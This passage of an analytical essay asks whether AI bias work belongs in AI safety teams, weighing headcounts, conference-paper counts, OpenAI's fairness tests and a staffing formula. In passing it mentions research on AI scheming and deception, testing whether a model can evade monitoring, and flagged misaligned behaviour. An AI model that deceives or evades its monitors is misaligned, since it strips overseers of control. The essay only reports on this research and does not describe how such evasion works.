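Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, wanted one name for the project of stopping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AI to make fair loans, because different problems are better thought about separately. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute likewise asked people to name the particular harm they had in mind, such as deepfakes. Clear names are useful, but they don't determine which work a lab should do, since a company could follow this advice and employ a hundred people on each problem.

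Yudkowsky also said that most people in the field of AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening the word to kill off efforts to prevent extinction. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the confusion was deliberate and benefited people preoccupied with diversity. Neither offered evidence of a plan. People who believe that discrimination makes a product unsafe have reason to say so, whatever they think about extinction.

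Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always defined "AI safety" broadly, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow the definition. Albergotti writes instead that for most of the previous decade the term was used informally by a small group worried about catastrophe, and that people who studied bias thought of themselves as working in a separate field. Neither account fits how the term was used in 2016 very well. Amodei and colleagues noted then that people often called accident risk "AI safety", and their examples ranged from a photo label to an AI more capable than people.

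Nelson answered the political worry by saying that the issues in a broad definition of safety, such as young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, have some support from both American parties. These examples show that a safety programme can include present harms without becoming partisan. But they don't include racial and sexual bias, the subject that people feared would cause political trouble.

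Albergotti sided with those who wanted to keep the subjects apart, and asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. This is a good argument for specialisation, but it works because the United States has a separate agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, that can sue employers for discrimination. Without one, the safety agency's narrow remit would be much harder to defend.

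The political worry is a prediction about public opinion, and nobody in the article measured whether including bias reduces support for work on bioweapons or loss of control. Leaving bias out can also look political.

Official definitions haven't settled whether bias work belongs in AI safety teams. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* divides the failures of current systems into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. It lists political bias under misuse, with censorship and surveillance, as a way for people to suppress free speech. A hiring model that marks down Black applicants against its makers' wishes seems to belong under misaligned AI. The document's categories can therefore separate two kinds of bias, and they don't establish who is responsible for either.

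### Britain's AI Security Institute

In February 2025, the UK government took bias out of the remit of its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute's work wouldn't change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start.

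Ten days later Peter Kyle (2025), then the Technology Secretary, explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias. They ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to bias and discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. Kyle added that the new remit matched what the public expected of such an institute.

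These reasons are larger stakes and division of labour. Neglectedness would not explain the list well, because the institute gained a new team for criminal misuse such as fraud and child abuse, which whole police units already work on. Those are also present harms, so the government was separating security from other subjects, rather than future catastrophe from present harm.

Ministers may also have feared political trouble. Putting bias next to freedom of speech suggests that they saw both as contested subjects, but this is a guess, since neither Kyle nor the press release gives fear of political trouble as a reason.

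The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported complaints that ministers were shifting from safety to national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who objected.

Leaving bias to other programmes works only as well as those programmes cover it. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models wherever they came from. But neither of the programmes that the letter offers for bias, as Kyle describes them, involves testing those models for discrimination.

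### Replies that answer only one reason

Each of the four reasons fails under different evidence.

| Reason for leaving bias to others | Who gave it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness | McAleese | A count showing that bias work is as short of people as catastrophic-risk work |
| Larger stakes | McAleese, Qureshi, OpenAI, Kyle | A much lower chance of catastrophe, or a moral view that gives priority to people already being harmed |
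| Specialisation | Amodei in Conn, OpenAI, Kyle | Finding that nobody else has the job, or that those who have it can't change the model |
| Fear of politicisation | Albergotti | Evidence that a broad remit costs no support, or that dropping bias costs more |

If a careful new count found equal numbers of people working on bias and on catastrophic risk, the neglectedness argument would fail. But McAleese also thinks the stakes are much higher for catastrophic risk. Suppose they are 100 times as high, the bias field is ten times as large, and the two problems are equally tractable. One more worker on catastrophic risk would then do 1,000 times as much good as one more on bias. If the fields were the same size, the difference would still be 100 times, so the advice would stay the same. OpenAI and Kyle would have no reason to change course either, since they hadn't relied on a count.

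If a lab's safety team has left bias to a fairness group and the lab then closes that group, the argument from neglect is barely affected, but the argument from specialisation no longer holds because it depended on colleagues who have now left. Anyone who defended the safety team on that ground should want the group reopened or the work reassigned. Someone who feared political trouble might still want the work kept away from the safety team, and could be satisfied by a separate group under another name.

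A moral objection can fail in the same way. A critic who convinces a lab that it must deal with discrimination by its own models has shown that somebody at the company should do the work. A safety lead who believes in specialisation can agree and say that another team should do it.

Headcounts bear directly only on the neglectedness argument, and the forum users who made it relied on visibility and press attention instead of counting.

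## Which field had more people, 2015 to 2026

Nobody appears to have counted bias workers and catastrophic-risk workers by the same method and compared the totals. Effective altruists have counted the people working on catastrophic risk several times. For bias, the best evidence is the number of conference papers, for which detailed counts start in 2020. In those counts, bias research had many more papers than AI safety research in 2020 but fewer by 2025. Most of the safety papers, however, are about how models work or how to stop people misusing chatbots. Conference papers specifically on scheming, bioweapons or keeping control of an AI that resists are still very rare.

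### Counts of people working on catastrophic risk

Hilton, writing for 80,000 Hours in 2022, estimated that about 300 people in the world worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, two thirds of them in technical research. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 100 to 1,500. Hilton left out people still training for such work, people who only wrote about it, and people in the wider fields of AI ethics and safety. Spending on reducing the worst risks from AI came to around $50 million in 2020.

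The same year, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) estimated that 400 people worked in AI safety, 300 as technical researchers and 100 in other roles. The usual estimate before that was about 100. Because the paper counted only AI safety, it can't show whether more people worked on bias.

In 2026 Qureshi cited a 2025 count of 1,100 people. Qureshi thought it might be too low because it covered only organisations that call their work AI safety. Qureshi estimated that a few thousand people were focused on the most important risks. The count adds up the estimated full-time staff of 68 active technical organisations (620 people) and 45 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy (489 people). Its compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

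The list undercounts some groups and overcounts others. It has 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but a member put the figure at about 18 and said that many Chinese groups and university researchers were missing from the list. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The policy half also includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both do a lot of work on present harms. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of them worked on the most powerful AI. So the count of people working on catastrophic risk probably includes some who work on bias.

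Even so, growth from 400 people to 1,100 in three years is far too large for this kind of error to explain. If the value of an additional worker falls in proportion to headcount and nothing else changed, an additional worker in 2025 contributed a little over a third as much as one in 2022. AI safety fellowships were also on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people in the field in 2025, although many of them will not find jobs in it.

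### Bias workers and budgets

No comparable list of people who work on bias seems to exist, and one would be hard to make. Effective altruists could list most of the organisations in AI safety because a fairly small community had founded or funded them. People who work on bias are spread across university departments, civil rights groups, regulators, technology companies, and the banks and employers that use AI. Many do it for part of the week under a job title like "data scientist" or "compliance officer".

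There are only rough signs that the field grew before 2020, and they don't show how many people were in it. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), bias attracted academics and company resources after researchers found that face recognition discriminated by race and résumé screening by sex. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) found that the number of published measures of fairness and bias had risen steadily since 2016. A conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT, first met in 2018.

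Spending figures are no better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey, carried out with McKinsey, of how much businesses expected to spend on "responsible AI". Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% planned to spend at least $25 million. If twenty of these companies each put a tenth of $25 million into bias, the total would equal the $50 million that Hilton reported for catastrophic risk in 2020. But responsible AI also covers privacy, security and accuracy, and the survey doesn't separate out the money for bias. Philanthropic funding for AI safety has also grown since 2020, to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

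The same survey suggests that fewer businesses are working on bias. The share actively working to reduce risks to "equity and fairness" fell from 29% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. In 2025, 29% were working to reduce the risk of autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems. That is little evidence of work on catastrophic risks, because these are mostly companies that use AI, and an unintended action could be as minor as an assistant deleting the wrong file. The decline in fairness work is evidence against the argument that bias can be left to businesses because their efforts keep growing.

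### Sorting 69,290 papers

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), provides the most detailed count of research. It covers all 69,290 main-track papers with usable abstracts at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences are on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. The ethics conferences published only 2.5% of the papers.

A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

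- **Ethics**: harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions.
- **Safety**: aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
- **Reliability**: robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or already deployed models.
- **General machine learning**: everything else.

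The study classifies papers on bias in language models as ethics unless they treat bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. The study is useful here because this rule puts nearly all bias work under ethics.

The model kept papers that were hard to classify as ethics or safety, which left 8,374 papers. A later version of the model reassessed these with longer instructions, scoring how central the ethical or safety concern was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that scored 1 and ended up with 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

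The researchers checked the labels by running a second model from a different company on samples of the papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, but only 0.46 on whether the concern was central enough. The two models gave the same answer to the second question 85% of the time, but most papers pass that test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. One researcher checked the models' 34 disagreements on that question by hand and sided with the original model in 29 of them.

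In 2020 the ten conferences accepted 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers. FAccT alone published 70 papers that year, about twice the safety total for all ten conferences. The number of safety papers then rose to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Safety passed ethics in 2025, when the conferences accepted 1,213 ethics papers. The number of ethics papers had also grown, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences grew too.

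The gap in 2025 is only 69 papers, so slightly different answers on the weaker label could reverse it, but they couldn't account for a 38-fold rise in five years.

Ethics is a wider subject than bias. Over the six years, 1,778 of the ethics papers (42%) were mainly about fairness and discrimination, 976 were about privacy and surveillance, and others covered subjects such as misinformation, copyright and regulation. Silva and Oduro report that the fairness share stayed near 40% throughout. That implies roughly 130 fairness papers against 34 on safety in 2020, 200 to 300 against 160 in 2023, 300 to 400 against 580 in 2024, and about 490 against 1,282 in 2025. So safety research overtook bias research in 2024, about a year before it overtook ethics as a whole.

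A separate count by Stanford HAI also found more papers on safety than on bias. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 992 papers on responsible AI at six conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024. The total reached 1,521 in 2025, including 641 under security and safety and 462 under fairness and bias, with some papers in more than one group. Security and safety had grown by 23% in a year and fairness and bias by 13%, so safety must already have been ahead in 2024, by about 520 papers to 410. Stanford HAI used a simpler method, a keyword search, and its safety group includes ordinary computer security.

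The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled in five years, so someone who started working on bias in 2025 joined a much larger field than they would have in 2020. Neither count shows bias research shrinking, and it became small only in comparison with safety research.

Some kinds of bias research are also small in absolute terms. Silva and Oduro looked for research on harm to Black people and found 254 papers in six years with a substantial focus on race, of which at most 77 name Black communities. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, and only 30 at the four machine learning conferences, which publish most safety research. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro conclude that researchers separate "catastrophe" from "bias" by who is harmed rather than how badly. They acknowledge that part of this pattern comes from their own sorting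 rule, which classifies most work on racial bias as ethics. But when they ignored that classification and looked at the words in each abstract, only three of the 254 papers described racial harm in the language of safety.

### Only 28 papers on the most direct dangers

Three topics make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models, accounts for 761. Another 422 are on red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, and 398 are on alignment training.

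Silva and Oduro found 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception, 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities, two about control (limiting the damage from a model that may be working against its developers) and one about biological risk. These 28 papers made up 1.3% of safety research, and papers on fairness outnumbered them by more than 60 to one.

Someone who says that bias has many researchers and catastrophe has few could reasonably cite this figure, but it is too narrow to represent all research on catastrophe. Each paper has only one main topic, so an interpretability paper on detecting a lying model may count only as interpretability. The 28 papers also exclude 113 on scalable oversight (supervising systems that can do things their supervisors can't easily check), 37 on the theory of how intelligent agents reason and choose, 18 on monitoring, and three on models that researchers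 deliberately train to misbehave. With those included, the total is 199, and fairness is ahead by about nine to one.

The disagreement is about the other 2,000 or so papers. Much of the growth came after companies released chatbots, as researchers turned from understanding models to attacking and restraining them. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacks, defences, alignment training and threat assessment rose from 18% to 60%. A method that stops a chatbot from writing insults may also stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and companies have commercial reasons to fund it for both purposes. Some alignment researchers think that work done for other reasons rarely helps with the hardest problems of advanced AI. If they are right, the part of safety research they care about is still neglected despite the field's growth.

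Bias researchers can also say that the count for their field includes loosely related work. Many fairness papers prove theorems about simple classifiers and do little for anyone who applies for a job through a chatbot. A fair comparison would treat such work the same way in both fields.

### A broader definition and a count of authors

Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly and found the two fields almost equal. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. They had no 2025 papers from two of the largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, so they missed part of safety's fastest growth.

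Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own collection and compared the labels. They gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but to only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety. Most of the other papers called safety were about the reliability of ordinary models or used safety words in another sense. The two fields therefore look nearly equal because Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explanation research as safety. Without that research, ethics would have been well ahead over the whole period.

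Roytburg and Miller come closest to comparing the number of people in each field directly. They count 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety, 7,264 who wrote only on ethics and 3,792 who wrote on both. Safety has more authors despite having slightly fewer papers. But 78% of all the authors had only one paper in the collection, and many of them may have been students or specialists in something else.

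These totals include everyone who wrote a paper, so they are not comparable with Hilton's 300, which counts people who work directly on existential risk. If fairness has the same share of ethics authors as of ethics papers, about 3,000 people wrote on fairness during the six years, ten times Hilton's figure. When all paper authors are counted, safety has 9,634 people.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone. The overall figure is higher because a link between the communities counts against each of them but only once in the total. The three percentages match exactly if the calculation leaves out every link to an author who wrote on both subjects, and those authors are 51% of the network. So the 83% seems to cover only collaborations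 between people who wrote on one subject.

The safety and ethics communities are still further apart than chance would predict. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. The figure for pairs of ethics authors is even lower, at 15.0%, which suggests that ethics research is loosely organised in general and that hostility between the camps isn't the only cause of the gap. This separation makes it less likely that the growth of safety research will supply people for bias work, though the large mixed group makes it more likely.

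### What conference papers leave out

A lot of safety research never reaches a conference. Silva and Oduro exclude preprints, workshops, journals and company reports, where AI companies and testing organisations publish much of their work. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research published their experiments on scheming on a company website. In the 2025 headcount, three organisations that mainly test models (Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute) have about 100 staff between them. Eleven conference papers on dangerous capabilities in six years seems too few for that many people, so the count of 28 papers understates the effort on catastrophe, perhaps by a great deal.

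Counting papers also misses some bias work. An engineer who finds that a bank's lending model rejects too many women usually fixes the model and writes an internal memo. Product teams, compliance departments and regulators may do more of this work than universities, and hardly any of it counts as research. Nobody knows which field a count of papers understates more.

A large share of fairness research also has little to do with frontier models. Of the 1,778 fairness papers, 883 are about who gets things like loans and jobs, 690 are about stereotypes and social bias, and 205 are about systems that work worse for some groups. Silva and Oduro don't divide these papers by type of model, but they make a rough estimate that about 79 of the 254 race-focused papers study language models or other generative AI. The yearly number of those papers rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025. If other fairness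 research is similar, most of it has been about other kinds of system. Audits are rarer still, with 67 papers in six years mainly about auditing algorithms for bias or similar faults. Most of the thousands of bias researchers a lab might cite have therefore never tested anything like its product.

All these figures describe the field as a whole. They can't show how many people at a particular company work on either problem.

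### When bias had more people

| What is compared | Years | Larger side | Papers or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety papers, Silva and Oduro | 2020 | Ethics | 318 to 34 |
| The same | 2025 | Safety | 1,282 to 1,213 |
| Fairness and safety papers, estimated from the same data | 2020 | Fairness | About 130 to 34 |
| The same | 2025 | Safety | 1,282 to about 490 |
| Fairness papers and papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk | 2020–2025 | Fairness | 1,778 to 28 |
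| Fairness and safety papers, Stanford HAI | 2025 | Safety | 641 to 462 |
| Ethics and safety authors, Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | Safety | 9,634 to 7,264 |

Bias research plausibly had more people than AI safety from 2015 to 2017, but this is unproven. Perhaps 100 people or fewer worked full time on AI safety, but research on bias in AI was also young, and nobody counted the people doing it. Bias researchers had their own conference by 2018, and they probably outnumbered safety researchers from 2020 to 2022. Fairness had about four times as many papers as safety in 2020, and the number of people working on existential risk was still in the hundreds in 2022.

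The balance shifted in 2023 and 2024. Since then, the premise that safety research is more neglected than bias work has been false for safety research as a whole, unless unpublished bias work is much larger than unpublished safety work. It is still true of published research on the most direct dangers, such as scheming and biological weapons.

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where each factor of ten is worth two points. Bias scores a little under one point higher than catastrophe using the 2025 estimate of fairness and safety papers. Catastrophe scores about 3.6 points higher using the count of 28 papers, and 1.9 points higher using the count of 199. All three differences are smaller than the four points that 80,000 Hours looks for, so even the count most favourable to catastrophe isn't enough by itself to put it clearly ahead.

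## Why outside researchers may not replace staff inside the firm

Defenders of bias work can accept that many researchers already study bias and still argue that the problem is neglected inside a particular company. That argument is weaker the more outside researchers can do the work of the company's own staff.

### Steps in changing a model

Suppose a chatbot gives women less ambitious career advice than it gives men who ask the same thing. The cause could be the text the model was first trained on, if that text describes few women in senior jobs. It could also be the reward signals, which are scores that people or other models give the chatbot's answers. Later training uses these scores to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the scorers slightly prefer cautious advice for women, the chatbot learns to give it.

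Correcting the fault takes several steps, and outsiders can do some of them much more easily than others.

| Step | What it requires | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a difference in treatment | Access to the model | Nearly everything, once the model is on sale |
| Measure how often users meet it | Records of private conversations | Make a rough estimate from public collections of chats |
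| Trace the cause | Training data, reward signals and unfinished versions of the model | Guess, by comparing released models |
| Correct the model | The ability to retrain it or edit its internals | Reword the prompt, unless the company has published the model's weights |
| Decide whether to release it | Authority in the company | Give advice, if the company allows early testing |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. When a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can retrain or alter the model. But the company trains its next model with its own data and reward signals, so an outsider's corrections to the published model don't carry over.

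AI companies choose some of the limits on outside researchers. In April 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, about a week with two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 and turned off the content filters for the tests. A lab could give fairness researchers similar access, which would let them find a bias before it affected any job applicant, though they would still depend on staff to correct it.

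### The ChatGPT names study

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes bias work that relied on private records. The company studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names, which users often give when asking for help with an email and which ChatGPT can remember in later conversations. OpenAI calls this first-person fairness because it concerns the person using the chatbot. Hiring audits deal with third-person fairness, where an institution uses AI to judge somebody else.

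The researchers had a model answer the same request for users with different names. GPT-4o, another of the company's models, then judged whether any difference between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Most differences were trivial, such as the chatbot greeting Jack with "Hey" and Jill with "Hi".

The researchers studied responses to millions of real requests to find out how often stereotypes appeared in ordinary use. GPT-4o read the transcripts and reported only general patterns, so that the researchers didn't see the chats. They checked its judgement on a separate set of public chats, where it agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes and less often about racial and ethnic ones.

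The study covered six models, 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI found no difference in the overall quality of answers. Names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases, rising to about 1% in some domains on older models. Stereotypes were most common with GPT-3.5 Turbo and in long, open-ended tasks such as writing a story. Some differences were hard to classify as good or bad. For instance, users with female-sounding names got more stories with female protagonists, which some of them may have liked.

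A rate of 0.1% is one case in a thousand. An outsider can send a chatbot many thousands of requests, but doesn't know which requests are typical. They would overestimate the problem if they tested only stories, and would probably miss it if they tested only arithmetic. The overall rate depends on how often people make each kind of request, and the company had the records to work that out.

The private records mattered much less for discovering that names make a difference. Outsiders can swap names too, and OpenAI published the instructions it used so that others could run similar experiments.

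The study mainly covered English text conversations and names common in the United States, but people also reveal their background in other ways. GPT-4o found fewer racial stereotypes than gender ones, but its ratings also matched human ratings less closely on race, so it may have missed some. Outsiders can't check the 0.1% figure against the same conversations because they are private.

OpenAI said in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard tests and would inform decisions about releasing models. It was still using a version in 2026. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's testing, OpenAI wrote that the model performed on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of two models released between them. A flat score could mean that little bias remains, or that nobody has been trying hard to reduce it.

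The 2026 test is narrower than the original study. According to the July system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses just over 600 prompts and compares only male and female names, with GPT-4o still as the judge. It chose prompts on which GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had often shown bias. Because these are about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, the company divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. That adjustment may be out of date, since a 2026 model could show bias on different requests. Somebody with access to recent conversations could choose new prompts and add race and other languages. So staff inside the company still had useful work to do after it built the test, although simply repeating the test probably takes little time.

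### What outsiders learned about hiring

Outside researchers have found biases in hiring that OpenAI's names study couldn't have detected, because it looked for stereotypes in answers to users, not preferences between job applicants. Gao and colleagues, whose audit found the reversal of the racial gap, needed no help from the eight companies that made the models. They also compared male and female candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of twelve later models, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most, by 5.80 points.

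Gao and colleagues think changes in the later stages of training explain the reversal, but they could not test this. OpenAI's engineers may have corrected the old bias deliberately, or the change may have been a side effect of training the model to avoid offence. An employee with the training records could remove one part of the training, retrain a small model and see whether the gap came back. Without such an experiment, nobody can be confident that the gap won't return in the next model. The gap varied even within Meta's Llama family. A small model from July 2024 had the audit's largest gap in favour of Black names, while a larger one released four months later showed no significant gap.

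Outsiders can also try to reduce bias by changing the prompt. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT identical résumés under different names and tried two such techniques. An employer could use these techniques without asking the lab for anything.

Prompts may not be enough to remove bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, both in commercial models such as GPT-4o and in models with published weights. The researchers had more success editing activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They found and neutralised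 the patterns that represented race and gender, which usually reduced the gap to under 1% and always to under 2.5%. Outside researchers can do this to Google's Gemma, whose weights are public, but they can't edit GPT-4o's activations, even though they can measure its bias.

Some of a model's bias depends on how employers word their job adverts. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with adverts that were worded differently. Adverts that stressed assertiveness lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Coded language suggesting that some groups were unwelcome had a larger effect on non-White candidates. It lowered their scores and, when the models played job seekers, made the non-White ones less interested in applying. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's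 demographic group. Real CVs seldom include one, so the effects may be smaller in practice. Even so, a lab that tested its model with a single neutral advert could miss a bias that its customers' adverts trigger, and outsiders are well placed to test many adverts.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) is about how audit results depend on the audit's design, a problem that insiders face too. Insiders have an advantage only if they can compare a test with how customers use the model and their managers let them do it.

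### The substitution rate

The substitution rate, s, is one outside researcher's effect on a firm's models divided by one employee's effect. If s is 1, an outside researcher changes the models as much as an employee does, and if s is 0.01, it takes a hundred outside researchers to match one employee.

A firm with n_in workers inside and n_out outside therefore gets the benefit of n_in + s n_out workers. If returns are logarithmic, the marginal value of one more inside worker is

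W / (n_in + s n_out)

where W combines stakes and tractability for the firm's own models. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody appears to have measured s for either kind of work.

In a hypothetical case, 4 people work on bias inside a lab and 2,000 work on it outside, while 100 people work on alignment inside the lab and 1,000 outside. W is the same for both.

| Substitution rate | Effective workers on bias | Effective workers on alignment | Where one more inside worker does more good |
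|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,004 | 1,100 | Alignment, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.096 | 196 | 196 | Equal |
| 0.01 | 24 | 110 | Bias, by 4.6 to 1 |

For bias work, s is probably far below 1, because most fairness research has been about systems unlike the lab's. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 outsiders study chatbots like the lab's, and each has a fifth of an employee's effect. Together they have the effect of 20 employees, so s, averaged over all 2,000 outsiders, is 0.01. Anyone who cites the size of the whole field as a reason for one lab to skip bias work is assuming that s is close to 1.

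The example also has twice as many outside workers on bias as on alignment, which is a premise of the neglectedness argument. But by 2025, conferences were publishing more safety papers than fairness papers. If the outside numbers were reversed, with 1,000 people on bias and 2,000 on alignment, one more inside worker would do more good on bias than on alignment at every substitution rate.

Higher stakes can reverse the result. If W is ten times as large for alignment and s is still 0.01, alignment is ahead by about 2.2 to 1, even though the headcounts favour bias by 4.6 to 1. Bias comes out ahead only if s is below about 0.003, meaning that it takes more than 300 outsiders to match one employee. Someone who believes in the tenfold difference can reasonably tell the next recruit to work on alignment because the danger is greater, even though bias is the more neglected problem inside this lab.

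Adding a researcher outside the lab contributes only s times as much as adding one inside it. If s is 0.01, a bias researcher who could work at either a university or the lab would do a hundred times as much for the lab's models by joining the lab. The formula leaves out other work the researcher might do at the university, such as improving the software that banks use to approve loans.

### Dividing a whole staff

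Someone choosing a job usually has to pick one field, so even a small difference in marginal value can decide which one, but a firm can divide its staff among several. Each person the firm moves changes the value of moving the next.

With equal stakes and a substitution rate of 0.01, bias starts out ahead by 4.6 to 1, but the lab shouldn't move all 104 of its workers to it. The best division is 47 people on bias and 57 on alignment, because each field then has 67 effective workers and another person would add the same amount in either.

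If the stakes are ten times as high for alignment as for bias and outsiders have no effect, the best division is about 9 people on bias and 95 on alignment. That is roughly a tenfold difference in staff, matching the difference in stakes, and the bias group still has work worth doing.

When outsiders do have an effect, the formula can put the best number of inside bias workers at zero. With the same tenfold difference in stakes, this happens once s passes about 0.0055. At that value, the 2,000 outsiders are worth 11 employees to the lab without taking anyone away from alignment. A manager who accepts the higher stakes and an s of 0.01 could therefore use the formula to justify assigning nobody to bias work.

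But the calculation assumes that outside researchers would have just as much effect on a lab with no bias staff. If nobody there has the job of acting on outside audits, s may be close to zero. Suppose the first person hired to do that job raises s from zero to 0.01. That person adds the equivalent of 21 workers, one from their own work and 20 from outside research that the lab can now use, while a second hire who leaves s at 0.01 adds only one.

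A single substitution rate also leaves out large differences between tasks. Outsiders can do almost all of a hiring audit but almost none of an analysis of private chats. If the lab assigns nobody to analyze those chats, the work goes undone, no matter how many people study bias at universities. A few staff inside the lab can concentrate on such tasks and rely on published research for the rest.

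For these reasons, a firm should rarely have no one working on bias, even when its next recruit should work on alignment. The right number of people is harder to work out. One person may be enough to repeat a test of 600 prompts, but building new tests and persuading engineers to retrain a model could easily take several.

### Three replies on behalf of safety teams

Defenders of the neglectedness argument can answer that published methods transfer. Outsiders invented the technique for neutralising race and gender inside a model, and an employee who copies it avoids years of research. This raises s, which strengthens the case for alignment because bias has more outside researchers in the hypothetical example. If s were 0.2 for both fields, one more inside worker would do about 1.3 times as much good on alignment as on bias. Still, a method transfers only if someone on staff applies it, and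 results from one set of hiring tests may not hold for a new model.

They can also point out that alignment work requires inside access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better behaviour to changes throughout training, including the mix of text it first learned from and the scoring of its answers. When the company simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders couldn't have made those changes or run that test on their own.

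Outside testers had trouble even with the company's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether the model could evade monitoring, but OpenAI reports that the institute couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

So s is probably low for alignment as well. This hardly changes the answer in the invented case, because the lab already has 100 people on alignment. With s at 0.01 for bias, bias would be ahead by 4.2 to 1 even if outside alignment researchers had no effect at all. A low s for alignment matters much more at a lab with a small alignment team. If only 10 people worked on alignment there and outsiders couldn't help them, alignment would be ahead by 2.4 to 1.

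The third reply is that another team in the firm may be better placed to do bias work. The formula allows for this, because n_in counts everyone in the firm who works on the problem, whatever their team. If the formula favours bias work, the firm needs another person on it, but not necessarily someone from the safety team.

The count of inside workers has to include people who reduce bias as part of another job. If 80 product engineers at the lab each spend a quarter of their time reducing bias, the lab has the equivalent of 24 bias workers instead of 4, and the advantage of adding one more falls from 4.6:1 to 2.5:1.

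The system card for GPT-5.6 fits this division of labour. OpenAI reports its bias test in its own section, which is separate from alignment and less than a page long. The section's placement and length don't show which team ran the test or how many people worked on it.

A separate team also needs some influence over releases. In the same system card, OpenAI sets score thresholds on several biology tests. If a model scores above them, OpenAI is more likely to treat it as dangerous and add safeguards. Its account of the names test gives no score that would lead OpenAI to retrain a model or delay its release.

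## Who handled bias inside the companies

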